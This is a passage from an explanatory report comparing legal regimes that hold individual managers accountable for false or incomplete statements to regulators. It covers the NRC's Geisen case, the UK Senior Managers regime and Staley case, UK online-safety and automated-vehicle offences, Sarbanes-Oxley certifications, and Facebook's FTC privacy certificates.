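Later that month a grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had helped prepare the responses. The charges included false statements under section 1001. In October 2007 a jury convicted Geisen on three of five counts and acquitted Cook on all counts. Another jury convicted Siemaszko on three of five counts in August 2008. Geisen received three years' probation, with four months of home confinement, and a $7,500 fine. Siemaszko received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. For someone with a career in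 nuclear power, a five-year ban could easily be a harsher penalty than either criminal sentence.

### How two tribunals judged Geisen's knowledge

Geisen asked for a hearing on his ban in February 2006. The NRC staff wanted to delay the hearing until the criminal case was over, but the commissioners refused (NRC, *In the Matter of David Geisen*, 2006). The licensing board still did not rule until August 2009, almost two years after a jury had convicted him. The board found that the staff had failed to prove he knew the information was false.

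| | Criminal trial | NRC proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A jury, in 2007 | A licensing board, in 2009 |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Mental state required | Actual knowledge or willful blindness | Actual knowledge only |
| Outcome | Guilty on three counts | Ban overturned |
| Appeal | Conviction upheld in 2010 | Decision upheld in 2010 |

The results look backward because the staff lost under an easier standard of proof than the one prosecutors had met. Normally the staff could have relied on the conviction to establish that Geisen knew his statements were false, since a person found guilty of a crime usually cannot deny the same facts in a later civil case. But the trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict him if he knew the statements were false or if he was willfully blind, which the NRC calls *deliberate ignorance*,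 and the jurors did not specify which they had found. The deliberate misconduct rule does not cover willful blindness, so a majority of the board decided that the staff had to prove his knowledge themselves.

One explanation is that the jury thought Geisen had avoided learning the truth. If so, the two outcomes are consistent, and the rule had a gap. Ginsberg disputed this. She noted that the staff themselves had argued that the evidence pointed to actual knowledge, and that the board saw nothing in the case resembling willful blindness. Geisen's defense was that he had sincerely believed the information was true, and the board was not persuaded otherwise.

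The appeals court, however, held that the evidence could support a conviction on either basis. The verdict doesn't show which one the jurors chose, or whether they all chose the same one. They may have found that Geisen knew the truth, and the board may have weighed the evidence differently. The conflict is therefore weaker evidence of gaps in the rule than it first seems. It better illustrates how uncertain it is to judge one manager's state of mind years later.

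In 2014 the NRC proposed closing the gap by adding willful blindness to the rule. Five of the six commenters opposed this, arguing that enforcement staff would struggle to distinguish willful blindness from carelessness and that one case in almost 25 years did not justify a new standard.

In the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the commission rejected several of the industry's legal arguments but dropped the proposal as impractical. It expected evidence of willful blindness to also help prove actual knowledge in all but rare cases. This may be right about cases that reach a hearing, but the commission overlooked managers who never face a case because they have learned to avoid bad news.

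The same standard can protect managers in other kinds of cases. A law-firm newsletter, *Nuclear Employer Alert*, described a board ruling on a manager named Shea, whom the staff accused of dismissing an employee for raising concerns. The board required proof of what Shea actually knew and rejected the argument that reasonable suspicion was enough. One judge dissented.

### What an industry ban adds to prosecution

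The Davis-Besse bans applied to people whom prosecutors did not put on trial, including Moffitt and Goyal. A ban is also easier to match to a person's role than a criminal charge, which brands even a minor participant as a criminal. Even if a ban deters nobody else, it protects the public by keeping someone the NRC does not trust away from reactors.

A ban costs some people more than others. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 a year in the nuclear industry and could earn $110,000 elsewhere. A five-year ban costs her $200,000, but if she plans to retire in a year, it costs her only $40,000. An executive whose company also runs gas plants might move to another division at the same salary. Bans should therefore deter mid-career specialists more than the senior people who direct them, unless the damage to an executive's reputation makes up the difference.

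The NRC's procedure is not always faster than a prosecution. Its investigators finished their Davis-Besse report in August 2003, but the staff waited more than two years, until January 2006, to issue orders that they considered too urgent to delay for a hearing. Geisen had served more than three and a half years of his five-year ban when the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board overturned it. The board's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2011) later denied his request that the government pay his legal costs.

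Even though the rule punishes only deliberate acts, an honest engineer might reasonably worry about this procedure, because she could lose her job on limited evidence and spend years clearing her name. The commission acknowledged in 1992 that an immediate order might put someone out of work before a hearing, but it gave priority to public safety. A quick and impartial review reduces the danger, though Geisen did not use his right to seek an early suspension of the order against him.

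### Whether the rule makes people more candid

The NRC based its arguments for the rule on expected deterrence. In 1990 it predicted that orders against individuals would be an effective deterrent, and in 1997 it wrote that extending the rule might deter false submissions. It did not measure the effect in either case. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in 2014 that the threat of prosecution already deterred people enough, and the commission dropped its proposal without deciding whether that was correct. The rule did not prevent a serious deception at Davis-Besse ten years after the rule was adopted, but a single failure cannot show how many others it prevented.

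Goyal's 1996 report was one of the most candid documents at the plant, and it became the NRC's main evidence that he knew the 2001 response was false. An engineer who wanted to avoid the same outcome could write less, or she could write just as frankly and then refuse to approve a statement that contradicted her own records. If she refused, the old report would protect her, but engineers will choose to do this only if they can object without losing their jobs.

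Researchers might be able to measure the rule's effect by comparing the accuracy of submissions from cask makers, whom the 1998 extension newly covered, with those from power plants, which the rule had covered since 1991. If personal liability makes people more candid, the cask makers should have disclosed more unfavorable test results and corrected more errors after February 1998, while the plants should have changed little. The researchers would need the original test records to check the submissions.

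## Regimes that assign named senior managers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acts against people after something has gone wrong, and it has to prove what they knew. British financial law requires a bank to name its responsible managers in advance, and regulators can penalize a manager for failing to take reasonable care even if she never lied.

The UK Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the financial crisis of 2007–08 and a 2012 scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that bankers had manipulated. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it.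 The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### How the British regime works

A firm generally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, such as chief executive or head of risk. The regulator assesses whether the candidate is "fit and proper", a standard that covers honesty as well as competence. In the 2024–25 financial year the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA 5,264, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

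Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities* that sets out what she answers for. The regulators also list responsibilities that a firm must assign to a senior manager. At a British bank, one of these is the integrity of the firm's financial information and regulatory reporting, so a named executive answers for the accuracy of its regular reports. At Cruise, by contrast, a paralegal could decide alone that a crash report needed no update.

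Banks and larger firms also keep a *management responsibilities map*, which shows how the individual statements fit together and who reports to whom. It should reveal any activity that no manager is responsible for. Firms also have formal handover procedures, which matter because a regulator may discover a false statement years after the manager has moved on.

If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can use the map and the statements to find the manager responsible for the activity involved. Under the *duty of responsibility*, she is guilty of misconduct if she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

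Suppose a bank reports that it holds £10 billion in cash and easily sold assets but really holds £8 billion because an analyst counted some bonds twice. Nobody lied, so a law like section 1001 would not apply to anyone. Under the British regime, the regulator would ask what the finance chief had done to prevent such errors. She would probably be safe if a second team had checked the figures and she had followed up on earlier mistakes, but probably not if auditors had warned her twice about double counting and she had done nothing, even though she believed the figure was right.

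Some employees below senior manager level do work that could cause significant harm. Firms must check each year that these employees are fit and proper, and issue them certificates. In June 2025, about 139,000 people held certificates for about 262,000 functions.

Nearly everyone at a firm, apart from support staff such as cleaners and receptionists, must also follow conduct rules, one of which requires them to be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers must also disclose appropriately any information that the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. Unlike a defendant under section 1001, a British senior manager cannot justify silence merely because the regulators did not ask for the information.

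The regulators can fine people who break these rules or ban them from the industry, without a criminal trial. Section 398 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly give either regulator materially false information when complying with its requirements.

### Who has to prove that the steps were reasonable

Under the law that Parliament passed in 2013, a manager whose bank broke a rule in her area would have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this reversed burden of proof, which never applied to anyone. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 instead required the regulator to prove that the manager had not taken reasonable steps. The regime started in March 2016, and this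 rule took effect that May.

The difference matters most when records are poor. Suppose a finance chief says she questioned her staff about a doubtful figure, but nobody wrote anything down and the staff cannot remember. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she wins under the present version but would have lost under the 2013 one. The 2013 version would have given managers a stronger reason to document every question they asked. Some of those records would have helped the bank catch errors, while others would only have protected the managers who wrote them.

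Managers have reason to keep a file of the steps they take, because a good one makes the regulator's case harder to prove. But they have to guess what it should contain, because regulators judge reasonable steps case by case. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) notes that its guidance takes into account how long a person had been in the role and how much time there was to act. The PRA decided not to expand that guidance, and the five respondents who commented either supported the decision or noted it. A longer list of approved steps might have given managers more certainty, but it could also have become a checklist that they completed mainly to protect themselves.

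### The Jes Staley case

The best-known case about candor under the regime concerned a letter Barclays sent the FCA about its chief executive, Jes Staley. In August 2019 the FCA had asked what the bank had done to satisfy itself that there was nothing improper in Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays' letter of October 8 said that Staley had confirmed he did not have a close relationship with Epstein, and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in December 2015.

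Both statements were misleading. Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his deepest and most cherished friends, and the two were in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015. Staley did not draft the letter, but Barclays relied on what he told it, and he confirmed that the letter was fair and accurate.

In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in financial services. He challenged the decision before the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million. It found that he had acted without integrity by recklessly approving the letter.

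Recklessness here means he knew of a risk that the letter would mislead the FCA and unreasonably took it. That finding would not have been enough for a conviction under section 1001 or a sanction under the nuclear regulator's rule. Under the British conduct rules, the nuclear regulator's staff would have had more ways to win their case against David Geisen, the Davis-Besse manager.

The FCA penalized the executive who approved the statement but announced no penalty against Barclays for sending it, which reversed the usual pattern.

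However, the case is weak evidence for naming managers in advance. The letter was about Staley's own friendship, so he knew the facts better than anyone who drafted it, and the FCA did not need a responsibilities map to identify him. It relied on the conduct rules rather than the duty of responsibility. The rules for approved bankers before 2016 already required them to be open with regulators, so the FCA might have won a similar case under those rules.

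In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The same reasoning could apply to an executive who passes a supplier's test results to a regulator without checking them, although Abarca's case did not involve a false statement to a regulator.

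Such cases are rare. Several firms and other organizations that responded to a 2023 government review said the regulators had taken very few enforcement actions against individuals. HM Treasury reported their concern that some senior managers might conclude that breaches would have no consequences.

### Named managers in British technology law

Parliament has adapted the idea for online platforms and self-driving vehicles, replacing regulatory penalties with criminal ones. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from companies such as social networks and search engines. Under section 103, Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. The manager must play a significant role in running the relevant activities or making decisions about them.

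This is much narrower than the financial regime. The manager is responsible only for the response to a single request, and Ofcom does not approve her appointment or receive a map of responsibilities across the company.

Under section 109, the company commits an offence if it gives Ofcom information that is false in a material respect and it knows this or is reckless about it. Under section 110, the named manager also commits an offence if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. She can be imprisoned for up to two years, fined or both. Prosecutors do not have to show that she knew the information was false. Related offences cover companies that ignore a request or destroy the information.

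Under the act, a named senior manager can defend herself by showing that she did not know the company had named her. Depending on the offence, she can also show that she was not a senior manager when it happened, or had been one for too short a time to prevent it.

If NHTSA had held this power in October 2023, it could have required Cruise to name a manager for the ten-day report. The manager would have had a strong reason to ask the engineers what the car did after the collision. But to convict the manager over false information, prosecutors would first have had to prove the company's offence, which requires knowledge or recklessness. That might have been hard at Cruise, where knowledge was so scattered, and the difficulty would have helped the manager.

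Ofcom's main information powers took effect on January 10, 2024. Its early penalties were against companies. In July 2024, it fined TikTok £1.875 million under older rules for video platforms for providing inaccurate data about parental controls. In October 2025, it issued its first fine under the Online Safety Act, charging the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. No prosecution of a named manager appears to have become public by the end of 2025.

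The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with safety claims. It covers companies that seek or hold authorization for self-driving vehicles, and those that operate vehicles without anyone in charge on board. Section 24 makes it an offence to give the government false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or to withhold information relevant to safety. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, which Section 25 raises to 14 years if the offence leads to a death or serious injury.

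These offences broadly follow a 2022 proposal by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The commissions wanted each company to nominate someone responsible for its safety case, the argument and evidence that its vehicles are safe. If the company's information proved false, that person would be guilty as well as the company, unless they could show that they had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Nominees at self-driving car makers would therefore bear a burden of proof that the government had removed for bankers, and they could face prison.

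| Law | Person named | When the person is liable | Who must prove whether the person took enough care | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regime | Every senior manager, before any breach | The firm breaks a rule in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps | The regulator | Unlimited fine and industry ban |
| Online Safety Act, sections 103 and 110 | A manager named for one information request | The company commits an information offence and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps | The prosecutor | Two years in prison |
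| Automated Vehicles Act, sections 24 and 25 | A person nominated by the company | The company gives false safety information or withholds it | The person accused | Two years in prison, or 14 after a death or serious injury |

The government planned to bring the full scheme for self-driving vehicles into force in the second half of 2027, so these offences have no enforcement record yet. The reversed burden should encourage a nominated person to investigate before he approves a safety case, and to keep a large file proving that he did. That file makes a vehicle safer only if the checks recorded in it could have changed his decision.

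### What the evaluations measured

The PRA published an evaluation of the British regime in December 2020, based largely on surveys and interviews. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior, though they were answering the regulator that enforces the regime against them.

The government began a wider review in 2022 and asked for evidence in March 2023. It received 83 responses from banks, insurers, trade bodies, law firms, academics and members of the public. Over two thirds said the regime had met its original aims, all of whom said it had helped firms improve governance, hold senior leaders more accountable and clarify their responsibilities. A third of respondents called parts of it administratively burdensome.

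People chose whether to respond, and most of the organizations that responded were regulated firms or bodies that represent or advise them. Their opinions are useful evidence on costs, which firms can observe directly, but weaker evidence on candor. A bank may believe that its managers have become more open, but it cannot easily know what they are still hiding, and it would have little reason to report that they had become less so.

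Most respondents said that behavior had improved, which is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that rare penalties have little effect. They may have been mistaken or polite. Or the regime may work mainly by means other than penalties, such as making clear who has to check a report or making a manager feel responsible because her name is on a document. The respondents credited the statements, maps and handover procedures with encouraging people to take more responsibility. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from assigning tasks clearly, and a company could get that part without any threat of punishment.

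Respondents also complained about defensive behavior, though they did not use that term. Some said unclear guidance might lead firms to do more than the rules required. Others thought the regulators had put process ahead of results, which encouraged firms to treat the regime as an overhead. Neither group gave a figure for how much unnecessary paperwork firms produced.

A second consultation, in 2025, drew 58 responses. The government's account, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), suggests that signatures alone may not make people careful. Firms with many certified employees reported carrying out thousands of individual assessments a year without clear added value, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority disagreed, arguing that certification supports a culture of accountability below the senior managers.

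Several firms also said that the regime deters foreign candidates for senior roles, particularly Americans. This fits the prediction that people will want more pay for accepting personal risk or take another job. But this is the firms' own account, and they also mentioned slow approvals and British rules on deferred pay as obstacles.

Australia adopted a similar regime for its largest banks in July 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. A broader version, the Financial Accountability Regime, replaced it for banks in March 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension funds in March 2025. Like the British rules, it requires named executives to take reasonable steps and be open with regulators. It relies heavily on disqualification and withholding deferred pay.

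Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney, studied the first version in *Does Executive Accountability Enhance Risk Management and Risk Culture?* (2023). People in the industry told them that executives had become more diligent about managing risk. This is somewhat better evidence than the PRA's survey, because independent academics are less intimidating than a regulator, but it still rests on what insiders reported about themselves and their colleagues.

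None of these evaluations measured whether the information that firms gave regulators became more accurate. The British regime took effect for different kinds of firm in stages between 2016 and 2019, so researchers might have been able to test this by comparing how often firms corrected their regulatory returns before and after the regime applied to them. The results would still have been ambiguous, because a rise in corrections could mean that firms were making more errors or that they were being more honest about them.

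### The 2026 changes and the paper trail

In April 2026 the government and both regulators announced changes meant to help halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable. Some took effect that month under the regulators' existing powers. Firms previously had to send an updated statement of responsibilities or map whenever responsibilities changed significantly. They now have up to six months to do so, and if responsibilities change several times in that period, they need to send only the latest version.

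The PRA had first proposed that firms send every version, but most respondents asked for the simpler rule. The PRA rejected a suggestion to stop requiring that the documents be up to date "at all times", so firms, though they file less often, still have to record each change when it happens. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that some respondents thought the saving would be relatively modest for this reason. Others worried that they would miss deadlines or that their records would stop matching.

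The new rule could also leave gaps in the regulator's information. Suppose responsibility for a bank's regulatory reports passes from one existing senior manager to a second on May 1, and from the second to a third on August 1. If the bank files its updates in October, the regulator learns that the third manager is now responsible, but may never receive a document showing that the second was responsible in June. If the bank sent a false report in June, the regulator would have to identify the responsible manager from the bank's internal records, which would be harder if the bank had kept them badly.

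Other changes removed paperwork that seems to have had little value. Firms can now issue certificates by email and do the yearly check as part of staff appraisals. Since July they no longer have to certify the same person for several overlapping roles, a change the FCA expected to eliminate about 15% of certified roles. TheCityUK, a financial industry body, had objected in *Our response to the HM Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential* (2025) that this would not cut certification costs by 15%.

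A few of the April changes extended accountability. Someone who fills a senior role temporarily, before a regulator has approved anyone, must now follow the senior managers' conduct rules, including the duty to disclose. Previously, an interim executive could have dealt with regulators under a lower standard than her predecessor.

The regulators also revised their guidance on the references that financial firms must give each other about former employees. If someone leaves during a misconduct investigation, the old employer should consider mentioning the investigation in the reference, provided it has reasonable grounds to believe the misconduct occurred. Two respondents told the PRA that this might breach employment law.

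The April changes mostly reduced what firms must send to regulators and did not alter the duty to take reasonable steps. A manager who fears a future investigation therefore has as much reason as before to keep notes, emails and minutes that show her diligence. If firms' internal records shrink over the next few years, the filing rules were probably responsible for much of the paperwork; otherwise, managers were probably keeping the records to protect themselves.

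Larger changes depend on Parliament. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on May 19, 2026, according to *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. The bill would remove the certification system and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute. *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) still described it as a bill on November 4.

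On October 22 the regulators proposed using the new powers to end formal certification and to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying a regulator instead of waiting for approval. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported the FCA's estimate that the plans would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime. This implies that compliance now costs them roughly £434 million a year. The FCA did not estimate the value of the misconduct the regime prevents, so these figures are not enough to judge whether the spending was wasteful.

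The FCA acknowledged that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, but pointed to firms' continuing duty to check their employees and the rules that senior managers would still have to follow. Some lawyers warned that letting firms vet their own appointments could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

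Under the proposals, regulators would also receive fewer reports of misconduct by employees below senior manager level. For most of these employees, a firm would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to do so. Firms had complained that the existing duty made them report trivial breaches. But if an analyst gave a regulator an evasive answer and received only a first warning, the firm would not have to report the case under this rule, and the regulator might keep relying on the answer.

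## Executive certifications from Sarbanes-Oxley to technology regulators

An executive who signs a certification answers for one document, whereas a British senior manager answers for a whole area of work. The law can prescribe exactly what the certification must say. The heads of US public companies have had to sign certifications since 2002, and several technology regulators have copied the idea. Courts and regulators have penalized some executives for false financial certifications, but in the technology cases they appear to have penalized only companies.

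### The two Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on July 30, 2002, after large accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. Sections 302 and 906 each require a certification from the chief executive and chief financial officer of any company that files regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The section 302 certificate goes into every quarterly and annual report. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each officer must state that she has reviewed the report. She must also state that, based on her knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits nothing needed to keep it from being misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances. The rest of the certificate concerns the company's controls, and includes a statement that the officers have told the auditors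 and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in financial controls.

The phrase "based on her knowledge" protects an officer who honestly believed a false figure, but it does not apply to her statement that she reviewed the report. If she signed without opening it, she certified something she knew was untrue, like the executive in the earlier braking example. She cannot qualify that statement, because the SEC does not let officers change any of the certificate's wording. Nor can she have someone else sign for her.

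Section 906, which is part of the criminal code, requires a shorter statement that the report fully complies with the securities reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. The statement has no "based on knowledge" qualification, but an officer commits a crime only if she knows the report falls short. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million if she also does so "willfully".

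The section does not define "willfully", but as with section 1001, courts may require that the person knew her conduct was unlawful. Suppose a chief executive knows that a report overstates revenue, but a lawyer has wrongly told her that the certificate covers only audited figures. She might fall under the lower level, while an executive who knew that signing was illegal would fall under the higher. Few people who knowingly certify a false report can plausibly claim they thought it was lawful, so in practice the two levels cover nearly the same people. Neither level covers an officer who was only careless or reckless.

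Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that section 906 does not appear to set a criminal penalty for failing to submit a certificate. An executive who doubts the figures can therefore refuse to sign without facing a criminal penalty under that section. The company would then have to file an incomplete report or none, which would quickly alert the SEC and investors.

### The duty to inform the signer

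Executives who certify only what they know have a reason to learn less. Congress tried to prevent this in section 302 by making the signers responsible for the system that informs them. They must certify that they have designed *disclosure controls and procedures* so that material information reaches them, particularly while the company is preparing the report. The 2002 rule also required them to evaluate these controls within the 90 days before each filing and publish their conclusions.

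The SEC left the details to each company but recommended a committee to decide what the company must disclose. It suggested members such as the chief accountant, the senior lawyer responsible for disclosure, the head of risk management and people from the business units. A company can violate the rule by having inadequate procedures even if its reports are accurate.

Officers who signed company reports were already liable for misstatements in them, as the SEC acknowledged. With the added statement about controls, an executive who says that nobody told her about a problem also has to explain why the system she called effective didn't get that information to her. She may have a good explanation, since a well-designed system can fail and an honest evaluation can be wrong.

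If Cruise's chief executive had been required to sign a similar certificate for crash reports, he would have had to ask how engineers' findings reached the paralegal who wrote the reports.

### Sub-certification

The chief executive of a large company cannot check every figure herself, so many companies use *sub-certification*, in which subordinates sign assurances about their parts of a report and senior signers rely on those assurances. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this, but the practice follows naturally from the duty to have working controls.

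Suppose a chief executive asks five division heads to certify their figures, and each division head asks ten unit managers to do the same and list any exceptions. A manager who would never have volunteered his doubts about a sale now has to list the sale, refuse to sign, or lie in writing. If he refuses, his superiors are warned before the report goes out. If he lies, prosecutors have a document showing what he told his superiors, which is useful because knowledge is usually scattered across a company.

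Sub-certification can produce a false report without anyone lying. Suppose each of 50 unit managers may leave out doubtful sales totaling less than $1 million, and each has $600,000 of them. All 50 can truthfully certify that they have no exceptions to list, and the chief executive never hears about $30 million of doubtful revenue.

Warnings can also get lost before they reach the top. If a warning has to pass through four people, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it has a 41% chance of reaching the top. With two people, the chance is 64%. Requiring another signature helps only if the new signer catches more problems than he fails to pass on.

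At worst, each person who certifies relies only on an assurance from the person below. The chief executive relies on the division head, who relies on the unit manager, who relies on an engineer's email from three months ago. All of them can truthfully say they know of no error without having looked at the data. The chief executive can then cite a file of signed assurances as evidence of her good faith, and the unit manager becomes the easiest person to blame.

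A company can reduce this problem by asking people to certify what they did. "I compared all 40 results in this report with the test log" is more useful than "this report is accurate to the best of my knowledge". A manager who never opened the log may be able to sign the second statement truthfully because they don't know of any errors, but the first would be false.

### Criminal cases over false certificates

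Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals and clinics in Alabama, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The case involved a $2.7 billion overstatement of earnings, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Two other HealthSouth executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty in 2003 to offenses that included false certification. Scrushy argued in a motion that section 906 was unconstitutionally vague (Quimbee, *United States v. Scrushy*), but a certification charge still went to trial.

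Five former HealthSouth finance chiefs testified that Scrushy was involved in the fraud. On June 28, 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. The trial took place in Birmingham, where Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist. John Coffee, a securities law professor, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) that jurors from a neutral city who had some financial experience would probably have convicted him quickly.

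Only one of the 36 counts came under Sarbanes-Oxley. Legal experts told the newspaper that jurors who doubted that Scrushy had tried to cheat shareholders were unlikely to find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. His signature showed that he had certified the reports, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false. Another lawyer concluded that "the 'I didn't know' defense is still alive and well". A third said the verdict could make lower-level executives think twice before cooperating with prosecutors, because they might hope to escape conviction too. The newspaper noted that the HealthSouth executives who had pleaded guilty ended up worse off than Scrushy.

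Scrushy fared much worse in civil cases, where the standard of proof is lower. He settled the SEC's accounting fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, and in 2009 a court found him liable for $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). His lawyers said he did not have the money.

Prosecutors won a certification case against the chief executive of Imperial, whose subsidiary bought biodiesel from another company and resold it as its own product to collect government incentives for renewable energy. Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2018) lists 21 counts of conviction against the executive, including securities fraud, false statements in SEC filings, and wrongful certification of annual and quarterly reports at the lower, "knowing" level.

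Both prosecutions combined the certification charge with fraud charges that depended on much the same evidence, so it is hard to tell from them whether section 906 lets prosecutors convict executives who would otherwise have escaped. Section 906 may matter more in plea bargaining, where a clear signature and a long maximum sentence pressure a finance chief to cooperate.

### The civil case against two Basin Water executives

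The SEC can bring a civil case over a false certificate without meeting the criminal standard of proof. In June 2011 it sued Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a California company, alleging that they had taken part in a scheme to inflate its revenue. Judge Manuel Real cleared both men of every claim in December 2013 after a two-week trial without a jury, according to the SEC's *Court Finds Defendants Not Liable in Financial Fraud Case* (2014).

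An appeals court set that decision aside in 2016 and ordered a jury trial. It held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false or misleading statements, so an officer does not satisfy the rule merely by signing. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts. It requires the chief executive and finance chief to repay bonuses they received in the 12 months after the faulty filing, along with profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The court held that they may owe this money even if someone else committed the misconduct.

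Jensen and Tekulve settled in September 2017, more than six years after the SEC sued, without admitting or denying the allegations. Jensen agreed to pay a $130,000 penalty and repay $1,551,077, and accepted a three-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen*, 2017). Tekulve agreed to the same penalty, repaid $1,200 and accepted a one-year ban (Justia, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al*, 2017).

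Jensen's repayment was about 12 times his penalty. A rule like section 304 does not require the regulator to prove what the executive knew, and it mainly takes back money he earned while the accounts were wrong. An honest executive may resent losing a bonus, but the rule does not accuse him of lying, so it should give him less reason to write defensively than the threat of prison would. It also gives him a reason to find errors before he is paid based on them.

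### Mark Zuckerberg's privacy certificates

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating an earlier privacy settlement. The company also agreed that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would regularly certify its compliance. "There's no ostrich defense," James Kohm, the head of the agency's enforcement unit, told NPR (2019). The FTC said any false certification would expose Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers to individual civil and criminal penalties.

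The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the agreement into effect. Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify that Facebook has a privacy program that meets the order's requirements in all material respects. They must also certify that the company knows of no material noncompliance that it has not corrected or disclosed to the agency. Once a year, they must certify the same things about the order as a whole.

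The second statement encourages Facebook to disclose violations. If the company discovers one it cannot fix before the deadline, it can make the statement true by telling the agency.

The order limits what the signers have to know. Zuckerberg "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" three kinds of information: his personal knowledge, sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, and his review of certain documents, mainly summaries of the company's privacy reviews and any material issues in its reports of data misuse. If an engineer reports a serious flaw to her manager and the manager leaves it out of his sub-certification, Zuckerberg can sign in good faith. But if she emails Zuckerberg directly, the flaw becomes part of his personal knowledge, so employees who want to protect him have a reason not to write to him.

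So Kohm's remark was too strong. Zuckerberg cannot ignore the summaries, but he does not have to investigate beyond them. The certificate is also the company's, and the order defines him as acting "solely in his official capacity". Prosecutors could still charge him under section 1001, but they would have to prove that he knew the certificate was false.

Other parts of the order make it harder for the signatures to become a formality. An outside assessor examines the privacy program every two years and may not rely primarily on assurances from management. Facebook cannot remove the compliance officers without the approval of a committee of independent directors. It must also keep, for five years, any documents that contradict or call into question its compliance with the order. This discourages the company from destroying unfavorable records but does not ensure that employees create them.

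In May 2023 the agency alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the order, and proposed stricter terms. That proceeding was against the company, and no public action against Zuckerberg or a compliance officer over a false certificate appears to have followed.

### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services requires banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to protect their computer systems. Each year they must report whether they complied during the previous calendar year. Under amendments the department made in November 2023, a company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the report.

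The signers can either certify that the company materially complied or acknowledge that it did not, identify the requirements it missed, and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The second option lets a company that has fallen behind file without making a false statement.

A certification of compliance must be based on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, and the company must keep those records for five years. The signers cannot defend a certification just by saying they believed it, because regulators can ask for the records and compare them with what was certified. The requirement will produce more paperwork, but some of it should be useful. For example, a security chief who cannot find evidence of backup tests learns that the company may not have tested its backups.

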